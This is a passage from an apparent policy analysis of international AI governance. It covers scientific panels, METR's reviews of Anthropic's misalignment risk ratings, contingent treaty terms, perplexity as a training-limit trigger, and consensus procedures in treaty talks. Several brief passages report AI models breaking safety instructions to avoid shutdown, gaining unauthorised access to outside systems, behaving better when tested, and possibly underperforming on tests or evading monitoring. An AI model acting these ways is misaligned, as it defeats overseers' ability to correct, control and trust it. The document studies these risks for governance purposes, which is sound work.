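| Exactly 150 | €15.05 | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | about €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | about €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | about €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | about €0.20 | 0% |

Groups succeeded only where holding back cost more than the €1 it saved. Better science helped, but only once it had become very precise.

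Hurlstone and colleagues then tested a more realistic sequence, in which the evidence improves partway through. They put 240 people into groups of six, gave each person $40 and let them contribute to a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund fell short of a threshold at the end, every player lost 90% of their remaining money. At first the players knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some groups received a warning that narrowed it to between $84 and $156, which did not help. Other groups learned that it was between $108 and $132, and they cooperated more and missed the threshold less often, though the improvement was not statistically reliable.

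Nobody can locate a dangerous level of AI nearly that precisely. The computation thresholds in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the EU's rules and California's law differ by a factor of up to 100. The players in these games also accepted that a threshold existed, which some governments doubt for AI. On the other hand, the United States has too large a share of the world's AI computing power to be modeled as one game chip in 150, and its restraint would change the odds far more than one student's €1. The result should worry anyone who expects a general scientific warning to produce cooperation, but it is less discouraging for a deal between two very large players.

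### Two scientific bodies for AI

The governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for a shared assessment of the evidence on advanced AI. The UK government commissioned it and appointed Yoshua Bengio as chair. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content. An earlier edition highlighted areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent" among specialists.

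Unlike with the IPCC's reports, governments cannot strike sentences from the International AI Safety Report and do not have to endorse it. The United States supported the first full edition in January 2025 but declined to back the second, according to Time magazine.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a more formal link to governments. The secretary-general drew up a list of 40 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, although two of the 40 are American. Two others are Chinese. Members serve in a personal capacity. Digital Watch reported that the draft rules of June 2025 barred UN employees and required members to disclose conflicts of interest.

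The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March and published its preliminary report in July, after meeting once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. According to the panel (2026), there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, will obey their instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel also warned that the gap between what AI can do and how well people manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". AI is making the expertise needed for biological weapons easier to acquire, but the panel considered the extent of that risk poorly understood.

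Governments face what the panel calls an "evidence dilemma". They may act on too little evidence if they act now, or too late if they wait for more. António Guterres, the secretary-general, went further than the panel's mandate allowed it to go, telling governments "Do not wait" in remarks published by the United Nations (2026). His advice may well be right, but it is a policy choice, and a government that dislikes it will find it easier to dismiss the science if the two are presented together.

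The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues object that readers cannot tell which findings were contested or how members resolved their disputes, even though the panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as agreement. That criticism is largely fair. A section on gaps in the evidence lists subjects on which the panel could reach no confident conclusion, including AI's effect on jobs, but it does not set out rival views on the likelihood of catastrophe, which is the dispute governments most need explained. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so the complaint does not come from opponents of the idea.

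They also want to know more about the panel's funding and its members' interests. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions, and its report contains no declarations of members' interests. Governments should be careful about treating the two AI bodies as independent confirmation of each other, because Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, and the panel's report repeatedly cites the report he chaired.

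IISD reports that the panel presented its findings at the Global Dialogue in Geneva, but no government had to accept or reject them. Line-by-line approval would force governments to take a position, but it would also cause delays and soften the wording. As a reasonable compromise, governments could approve a single page of findings each year and leave the rest to the scientists.

### Evidence inside companies

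Seismologists could record a foreign explosion from thousands of kilometres away, and chemists could detect a banned gas in the air, but the best evidence about an advanced AI model is usually inside the company that built it. The UN panel notes that, apart from some disclosures required by law, government experts mostly receive the test results that developers choose to share.

METR is an American non-profit that tests advanced models. *METR's Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents inside four American companies that had agreed to take part (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). METR has also reviewed Anthropic's own assessments. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a section of Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

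In its next assessment, published in August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in the previous one, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion of that rating. The reviewers had seen only the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have removed passages from the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and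 called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

A government that had read only the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring. The agreement on "low" also hid a difference that matters for policy, because safety that depends on the models' limits will shrink as the models improve, whereas good safeguards might keep up.

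METR soon got better access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, and that it would have no veto over their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. But the company could still redact confidential information. The evaluators could state their main conclusions about how far AI was speeding up AI research in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, to keep out information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

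On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Chinese officials, who had no say in choosing METR, would have to take both judgments on trust. Washington and Anthropic would be most reluctant to share the evidence that might persuade those officials.

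Preparing for outside scrutiny can still lead a company to facts it had missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of model tests and found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while collecting records for METR, staff noticed a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

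### Evidence that dates, and events that have not happened

The October review covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. By the time it appeared 97 days later, the company had released a newer model, Claude Opus 5. An international body would be even slower. According to the UN panel's figures, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. An annual report can describe that trend, but a government cannot use the report to decide whether a newly released model is safe.

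The UN panel plans short briefs between its annual reports. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had proposed a fuller schedule, in which each working group would issue a report and update it six months later, with special reports on urgent subjects. These updates would help most if the experts also said in advance what new result would make them change a finding. American officials gave no such warning to Soviet supporters of the Geneva system in 1959.

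No AI catastrophe has occurred, so experts cannot estimate its probability from past cases, however much time they are given. After three years without a catastrophe, statisticians using the usual 95% standard could rule out only an annual chance above 63%. To rule out a chance above 1% a year, they would need about 300 uneventful years, assuming the risk stayed the same while the technology changed. Experts therefore have to estimate the risk from parts they can study, such as whether a model can copy itself to another computer, whether it tries to, and whether its operators would notice.

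Even those parts are hard to measure. Some models can tell when they are being tested and might behave better as a result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this as a limitation, along with the possibility that relevant abilities or tendencies change suddenly as models grow. Two honest experts can watch the same test, see no misbehaviour and disagree about whether the model is safe or is behaving well only because it is being tested. A joint report should state that disagreement, because an average of their opinions would not describe what either believes.

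Governments can still agree on many individual points before they agree on the whole. It would be easiest to start with models that anyone can download, since American and Chinese scientists could examine identical copies without a company's permission. They could run the same tests separately, compare the results and look for the causes of any differences. They would learn little about the most advanced models, which companies keep to themselves, but they would find out whether their methods give consistent results, as the seismologists did in 1984, twelve years before there was a treaty to use those methods. Governments that cannot wait that long will need agreements that work while the facts are still in dispute.

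## Agreements that depend on what happens

Governments that disagree about how likely a danger is can still agree on what each will do if it appears. In a contingent agreement, duties begin, change or end when the parties observe a stated event. Howard Raiffa recommended such agreements in *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982), and David Lax and James Sebenius developed the idea in *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986). Negotiators do not have to settle whose forecast is right, because each can accept terms that look good under its own forecast. Companies often make such agreements. If the seller of a business expects sales to double and the buyer doubts it, the buyer can pay a modest price now and more later if sales do double.

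### Trading on different forecasts

Suppose two states are negotiating a limit on AI development, and each judges the deal by its own forecast. State A thinks there is a 60% chance that a dangerous AI capability will arrive within three years, while State B puts the chance at 10%. The limit would be worth 200 points to A if the capability arrives and nothing if it doesn't. B would lose 100 points whenever the limit applied.

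| | A's expected gain | B's expected cost | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit starts at once | 60% × 200 = 120 | 100 | 20 |
| Limit starts only on arrival | 60% × 200 = 120 | 10% × 100 = 10 | 110 |

The conditional limit gives A the same protection as the immediate limit, with a tenth of the expected loss to B. It also leaves much more room for bargaining. Both would expect to gain if A gave B anything between 10 and 120 points in return, whereas the range for the immediate limit is only 100 to 120.

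Part of the improvement would remain even if B shared A's forecast of 60%. The conditional limit would then yield 60 points (120 − 60), 40 more than the immediate one, because B would give up nothing if the danger never came. The other 50 points exist only because B thinks the danger probably won't come. At least one forecast must be wrong, so at least one side is getting a worse bargain than it thinks. If A gives B 65 points in advance and the true chance is 10%, A has received protection worth only 20.

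A conditional offer also tests whether a government believes its own forecast. Suppose B insists that the danger has only a 10% chance of arriving, but turns down 30 points for a limit that would start only if it arrives. Either B privately thinks the danger is more likely than it admits, or it objects to something else, such as the inspections needed to detect the danger.

### When the event occurs

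When the capability arrives, B's expected loss rises from 10 points to 100. B already has A's money, and may deny that the capability has arrived or declare that circumstances have changed. A can foresee this, so it may never make the offer.

A could pay B on arrival instead of in advance, but B would then need at least 100 points to make compliance worthwhile. A expects to have to pay, so it counts a promise of 100 points as a loss of 60. B thinks the payment unlikely and values the promise at only 10. The joint gain falls from 110 to 60, and the parties lose everything they had gained from having different forecasts.

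A deposit costs less. B could deposit 100 points with a third party and lose them if it refused to apply the limit. If B could otherwise have earned 3% a year on the money, a three-year deposit would cost it about 9 points, leaving a joint gain of about 101. But no great power is likely to deposit a sum as large as the profits of its AI industry. Finke mentions a technical substitute from earlier proposals, in which governments would each hold keys to the others' AI infrastructure and could halt development by withholding them. Nobody has built such a system at that scale, and Finke assumes that a government would mainly risk its reputation by breaking the agreement.

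### What a trigger has to do

The parties need a trigger that both can observe and neither can hide or fake. In the example, B might conceal a dangerous model in a laboratory, while A might falsely announce that one has arrived because the limit would also slow down a competitor. The trigger has to come early enough for the limit to help, and the parties have to arrange the penalty for refusing the limit before the trigger occurs.

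In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds that would transfer buyers' money to poor countries if a disease outbreak met certain conditions. The conditions were precise, but they were a poor guide to when countries needed help. For Ebola, one condition was at least 20 deaths in a second country. An Ebola epidemic killed more than 2,200 people between 2018 and 2020, almost all of them in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the bonds paid nothing. For Covid-19, the conditions included a wait of 12 weeks from the start of the outbreak. They were met only on 31 March 2020, almost three weeks after WHO had called the outbreak a pandemic, and the bonds then released about $196 million.

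A 1936 naval treaty had a much simpler trigger. Britain, France and the United States limited the guns of new battleships to a calibre of 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan or Italy had not accepted it by 1 April 1937. Japan refused, and nobody could dispute that it had. Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns because it wanted the ships quickly. American designers had left room for either size, so they switched to the larger guns.

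For AI, preparing for both outcomes would mean training inspectors and keeping a register of advanced chips before the outcome was known. If this reduced B's gain by 5 points from the start, the joint gain in the example would fall only from 110 to 105.

The governments that negotiated the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran decided in advance how to enforce it. If a participant notified the UN Security Council of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so governments friendly to Iran could not use a veto to stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. But Russia and China declared the step invalid, and the procedure could not make them apply the sanctions.

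### If-then commitments by companies

AI developers have made conditional promises since 2023. Researchers call these "if-then commitments" because the developer promises that if a model can do a specified dangerous thing, specified safeguards will be in place before the developer goes further. Anthropic's first such policy, from September 2023, tied stronger security and testing to a series of capability levels and committed the company to pause if its models' capabilities advanced faster than its safeguards.

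Anthropic had trouble telling whether a model had reached a given capability level. In May 2025 it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons, although it had not established that the model could. This was a sensible precaution, but it changed the trigger from confirming a danger to being unable to rule one out. Under an agreement with that weaker trigger, a sceptical government would have to accept restrictions far more often.

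In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, arguing that stopping would do little good while less careful rivals carried on. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 already allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both companies had the same problem as B, since the promise is hardest to keep when the dangerous capability is close. A company can also rewrite its policy without asking anyone. A treaty would at least make a government change its commitment openly, and other governments could promise to accept the same limit at the same time.

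Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a "conditional AI safety treaty" in 2025. Models above a threshold of computing power would have to undergo audits, and a network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if the auditors found unacceptable risks. Governments would probably argue most about who appoints the auditors, because deciding whether a risk is unacceptable takes judgment, while the computing threshold is easy to state as a number.

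### Limits that start first and loosen later

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty of November 2025 would halt the largest training runs from the start rather than after a warning sign. The halt would last until superintelligence could be developed safely, possibly for decades. Since nobody knows at what scale the danger begins, they would rather set the threshold too low than too high. They also expect monitoring to become harder with delay, as chips spread and AI systems speed up AI research. Inspectors who started only after a dangerous model appeared would first have to find the chips. Under the treaty, any computing power greater than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

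These are good reasons to set up monitoring early. They are less likely to persuade B to accept the limit itself, because how much B loses now depends on how soon the limit ends. Suppose B would lose its 100 points evenly over three years. If B trusts the others to lift the limit after one year should the danger prove remote, it expects to lose about 33 points. If it thinks they will always find a reason to keep the limit, it expects to lose all 100, as with an unconditional limit.

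The draft's exit conditions are therefore as important to a sceptical government as its thresholds. As quoted by Finke, they include an "established consensus" that methods of aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse, and a "globally-monitored AI development project". None is defined numerically, so a government that wants the halt to continue could dispute for years whether a consensus exists.

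Finke examined the exit terms of arms control and environmental treaties going back to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. None stated a condition that would show the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. Most let a country leave, often after it cited "extraordinary events". The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty this way in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but other parties still dispute whether the withdrawal was valid.

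Finke rates possible conditions for relaxing a training limit by how accurately they would track the danger and how easily governments could verify them. The table's last column draws on Finke's discussion of how each condition could go wrong.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Companies prepare to speed up as soon as the limit expires |
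| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Someone who wants to keep the limit causes an incident |
| A joint international AI project | Medium | High | A country whose participation is required holds out |
| Progress in safety research and planning | High | Medium | Governments and experts weigh the risks differently |

The "high" rating for verifying an absence of incidents seems generous. Finke acknowledges that it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm, and Anthropic's first search of its own test records missed an incident. More importantly, even a real absence of incidents under strong limits is weak evidence that removing those limits would be safe.

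Because no condition is both accurate and easy to verify, Finke recommends postponing the choice of conditions. The limit would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This reverses the order used for ozone, where governments postponed the controls. But the proposal gives too much power to a government that wants the limit to end, because that government could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Finke mentions a variation that would remove this advantage by letting a designated group of parties approve the next phase.

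A fixed term can still work if most parties value the agreement when the term ends. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

Finke would also let a government leave on four months' notice, mainly in case a country outside the agreement started to catch up. The period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. It is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 agreements. A government could further reduce the others' real warning by building its data centre before giving notice.

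### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a yardstick that developers could use for shared limits. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens:

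log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69. Better prediction lowers the number. OpenAI measures log-perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text. Researchers also call the number "loss" in this setting.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test, though he does not know what they will be. In the same paragraph, reproduced in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he also suggests that developers should stop at an agreed limit until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone for resuming would be a successor to the tools that now check models' written reasoning.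 Pachocki left open both the exact limit and the exact conditions for resuming.

Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew and as "human capabilities grow", in a statement quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Growth in human capabilities would be much harder to measure than a model's loss.

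Perplexity has advantages as a trigger. It is a single number, and developers can watch it approach a limit, whereas a catastrophe comes without such warning. But the warning may be short. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that log-perplexity on OpenAI's test fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A limit set 0.1 below the current level would give governments about four and a half years to prepare at the old rate, but less than eight months at the new one.

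Observers disagree about whether the new rate will last. *gw's Shortform* (2026), an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, progress should slow once OpenAI has caught up. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers have suggested another reason for caution. Broader measures of capability show no similar break in the trend, perhaps because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

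Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own curve, but objected to basing a limit on loss, mainly because loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. The table shows losses and capability scores for four OpenAI models. The losses come from Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026). The scores come from Anthropic's internal index of overall capability and are also in 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

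| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the most capable of the four. Kaplan writes that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. Similarly, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored hardly better on this measure than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, although OpenAI's models had become far more useful in the meantime.

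Kaplan also thinks that companies could make their loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit would give them a reason to do this, although companies usually try to score well on tests. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives a probability of zero to every token containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that, but smaller changes would also work. Cutting the probability of one correct token in every thousand by a factor of about 500 million would raise log-perplexity by 0.02, which is the whole width of Pachocki's window and about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate.

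Kaplan's last objection is that a company prevented by a limit from improving its pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from people's intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of training environments contributed to recent incidents.

Even the unit of measurement could favour one company. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, the models' log-perplexities are 0.90 and 0.69, so the second model would already appear to be in Pachocki's window. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, and OpenAI staff quickly replied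 that an adjustment would be easy. The mistake would be serious if nobody noticed it before a treaty was final.

Kaplan's first objection is convincing and rules out loss as the only trigger, but there is a better case for using loss as one trigger among several. Larsen and colleagues accept most of the criticisms but still favour a limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit applied. If the limit ended, or someone stole the methods, progress could jump suddenly. A treaty that loosened its limits in small steps would reduce that danger.

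The main alternative, the amount of computation used in training, has also become less reliable. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, so those models would fall below California's legal threshold for a frontier model. Scher and colleagues expected this kind of change, and their draft treaty lets governments change the thresholds after it takes effect.

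### Combining several measures

Kaplan would supplement loss with three other measures: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. Companies could manipulate some of these measures too, for instance by training a model to do badly on a test. Anthropic was also least willing to let METR publish the evidence on AI speeding up AI research in October.

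How the parties combine the measures matters as much as which ones they choose. Suppose each of three measures detects a dangerous capability 70% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when the capability is absent. The table applies these rates to States A and B, assuming the errors are independent. The figures are rounded.

| The limit starts when | A's expected gain | B's expected cost | Joint gain |
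|---|---|---|---|
| The only measure used gives an alarm | 84 | 16 | 68 |
| Any one of three gives an alarm | 117 | 34 | 83 |
| At least two of three give an alarm | 94 | 10 | 84 |
| All three give an alarm | 41 | 4 | 38 |

A would prefer to act on any single alarm, and B would prefer to wait for all three. Requiring two alarms produces about the same joint gain as acting on any one, but B loses less than a third as much, so this rule should be easier to agree on. The rule works only if no single trick can defeat two measures, so the parties would do better to combine different kinds of evidence, such as a company's loss curve, the electricity used by its data centres and tests run by outsiders, than to use three similar tests.

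The first response to an alarm could also be milder than the full limit. Landymore reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and Kaplan suggests combining his measures with such waits. Under a treaty, an alarm could bring in inspectors and pause the next training run for a fixed number of weeks. The full limit would follow only if the inspectors confirmed the danger. B would have to accept a short, known delay at first, and A would have some protection while the two governments argued about the inspectors' findings.

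## When one state blocks consensus

Even an agreement whose duties begin only after an alarm must first be adopted, and under consensus a single government can block adoption. An objection has the same effect regardless of how many states object or how much they would lose. This gives the most power to a government that is content with no agreement. Other governments know this and often weaken a text in advance to avoid an objection.

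Suppose an agreement would be worth 100 points to the states that want it and would leave one reluctant state 5 points worse off. A concession worth a little over 5 points would compensate that state, but because it can block the agreement, it can hold out for almost 100. If the others could go ahead without it and still gain 60 points, they would concede at most 40. The option of going ahead limits what the reluctant state can demand, even if the others never use it. But if that option would be worth only 5 points to them, the reluctant state could still demand up to 95.

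### Making the objector speak

The easiest remedy is the silence procedure, which keeps the consensus rule but makes an objector act openly. The chair circulates a final text with a deadline. A government that cannot accept the text must tell the chair before then. If none does, the chair declares the text adopted. NATO, the EU and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) all use the procedure. At the OSCE, the chair proposes it at a meeting and names the exact time when the silence period ends, and objections must be in writing.

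In March 2020, when the pandemic stopped the UN General Assembly from meeting, it allowed its president to circulate draft resolutions that would pass if no member objected within a set period of at least 72 hours. A text on solidarity against Covid-19 passed this way on 2 April. A rival Russian text, which also criticised sanctions, failed because several Western governments and Ukraine objected. The Assembly can normally decide by vote, so this procedure gave each of its 193 members a veto they did not usually have.

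In June 2020, Britain broke silence on a draft declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary, objecting on behalf of six governments that included the United States and India. They disliked the phrase "shared vision of a common future", which resembled a slogan of Xi Jinping's. The objection was specific enough for drafters to resolve by changing the wording. The final version refers to the "common future of present and coming generations", and the General Assembly adopted it in September.

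The procedure also discourages objections because each opponent would rather let another one object. Suppose n governments would each lose d points if a text passed and c points in goodwill by objecting, where c is less than d. If they cannot coordinate, each is indifferent between objecting and staying silent when the chance that all the others stay silent is c/d. The chance that nobody objects is then (c/d)^(n/(n−1)). If c/d is 0.3, the text passes 9% of the time with two opponents and 26% of the time with ten. Opponents can avoid this problem by objecting together, as the six governments did in 2020. The procedure also doesn't deter a government that is willing to object in public, as Russia showed in the talks on autonomous weapons.

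### Declaring consensus over an objection

Few bodies define consensus precisely, so a chair has some freedom to decide whether a complaint counts as a formal objection. The chair of the 2010 climate conference in Cancún overruled Bolivia. Two years later in Doha, the conference president, Abdullah bin Hamad al-Attiyah, declared an extension of the Kyoto Protocol adopted while Russia was trying to object. Russia, Ukraine and Belarus wanted to keep more of the surplus emission permits they had held since Soviet industry collapsed. Al-Attiyah said the conference report would reflect Russia's view.

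The decision stood, and Russia took no emissions target under the extended protocol. In Bonn the following June, the three governments refused to approve the agenda of one of the climate convention's standing bodies unless it included a discussion of how the conference takes decisions, and the body lost two weeks of work as a result.

Huang Runqiu, China's environment minister, took a similar risk in December 2022 as president of the UN biodiversity talks in Montreal. Minutes after the Democratic Republic of the Congo said it could not support the proposed global framework, he declared it adopted. A UN lawyer explained that Congo had not made a formal objection. Other African delegates protested, but the adoption stood.

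Some bodies write an exception to consensus into their rules. In 1992 the OSCE's forerunner agreed that it could act without the consent of a state that had grossly violated its commitments, and it suspended Yugoslavia that July. Because every member had already accepted the rule, it was much harder to call the suspension a trick.

A chair can probably overrule an isolated government if the agreement will work without that government's help. If a chair overruled the United States or China on AI, that country would deny having accepted the text and might stop attending the talks.

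### Taking the text to a body that votes

In August 1996 the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body of 61 states that works by consensus, had nearly completed a treaty to ban nuclear tests. India objected because the text set no timetable for nuclear disarmament, and because the treaty could not enter into force unless India ratified it. India also refused to let the conference forward the text to the UN General Assembly. Australia then submitted the same text to the Assembly as a draft resolution, which any member may do. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3 (India, Bhutan and Libya), with 5 abstentions.

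The manoeuvre took only a few weeks because Australia left the text unchanged. The treaty therefore still could not enter into force until 44 named states with nuclear reactors had all ratified it. India was one of them, so although it could no longer block the treaty's adoption, it could still prevent it from taking legal force.

Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty, which restricts weapons exports that would fuel atrocities, planned in advance for a blocked consensus. The United States had made consensus a condition of its support in 2009, and a first conference failed in July 2012 when the United States asked for more time. The General Assembly called a final conference for March 2013 and told the conference's president to report back immediately afterwards, so that the Assembly could vote on the treaty if consensus failed again.

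On 28 March Iran, North Korea and Syria objected. Mexico suggested declaring consensus anyway, since no rule defined the word, but Russia protested and the conference president, Peter Woolcott of Australia, ruled that there was no consensus. Kenya then announced, on behalf of a group that included the United States and Britain, that they would take the text to the Assembly. The Assembly adopted the treaty five days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. This time any 50 ratifications could bring the treaty into force, so no single government could block it.

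### Leaving for a new forum

Moving a text to another body does not help if the text has already become too weak. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, and in May 1996 they restricted anti-personnel landmines but did not ban them. That October, Canada hosted a meeting in Ottawa for governments that favoured a ban. On the last day of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty banning the mines.

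Austria drafted the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. To participate fully in the final talks in Oslo, governments had to endorse a declaration in favour of a ban, and delegates could adopt the text by a two-thirds vote. These rules made it very hard for a participating government to wreck the treaty. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and the option of a nine-year delay, but found too little support and withdrew its proposals. In Ottawa that December, 122 governments signed the treaty.

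Opponents of nuclear weapons borrowed the idea but worked within the UN. In December 2016 the General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to open negotiations on a ban. The conference adopted a treaty on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with 1 abstention. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

| Treaty | In force | What the objectors and absentees did later |
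|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | No | India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and then stopped, but neither has signed |
| Landmine ban, 1997 | Since 1999 | The United States, Russia and China have not joined; the United States mostly stopped using mines but sent some to Ukraine in 2024 |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | Since 2014 | Iran, North Korea and Syria have not joined; China, which had abstained, joined in 2020 |
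| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | Since 2021 | No nuclear-armed state has joined |

The landmine treaty probably did the most to change how non-members behaved. Open trade in the mines almost ceased, and China stopped exporting them even though it didn't join. But mines are cheap and of limited military value, so a large army could give them up without losing much. Even the norm against mines weakened when members felt threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states all decided to leave the treaty after Russia laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine.

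Nuclear-armed governments have ignored the nuclear ban, which would require them to give up weapons they think guarantee their survival. Advanced AI looks more like nuclear weapons than landmines in this respect, because the US government describes its lead in AI as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

### Starting small and admitting others

A group of states can also start without the others and admit them later. In December 1996, 29 governments at the World Trade Organization promised to abolish tariffs on computers, chips and telecommunications equipment, but only if participants accounting for about 90% of world trade in those goods had joined by April 1997. This "critical mass" condition meant that no government had to cut its tariffs while most of its competitors kept theirs, and that no small exporter could block the deal. Enough governments joined in time. China joined in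 2003, and more than 80 WTO members now take part.

The Missile Technology Control Regime began in 1987, when seven rich democracies agreed to restrict exports of missiles and their parts. This informal arrangement now has 35 members, who admit newcomers by consensus. China applied in 2004 and has still not been admitted. A group that wants outsiders to join would do better to publish its entry conditions and accept any state that meets them.

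Small groups of states can also make staying out expensive. The Montreal Protocol banned its parties from trading in CFCs with states outside the treaty, so a country that refused to join lost suppliers and customers.

### The Russian draft

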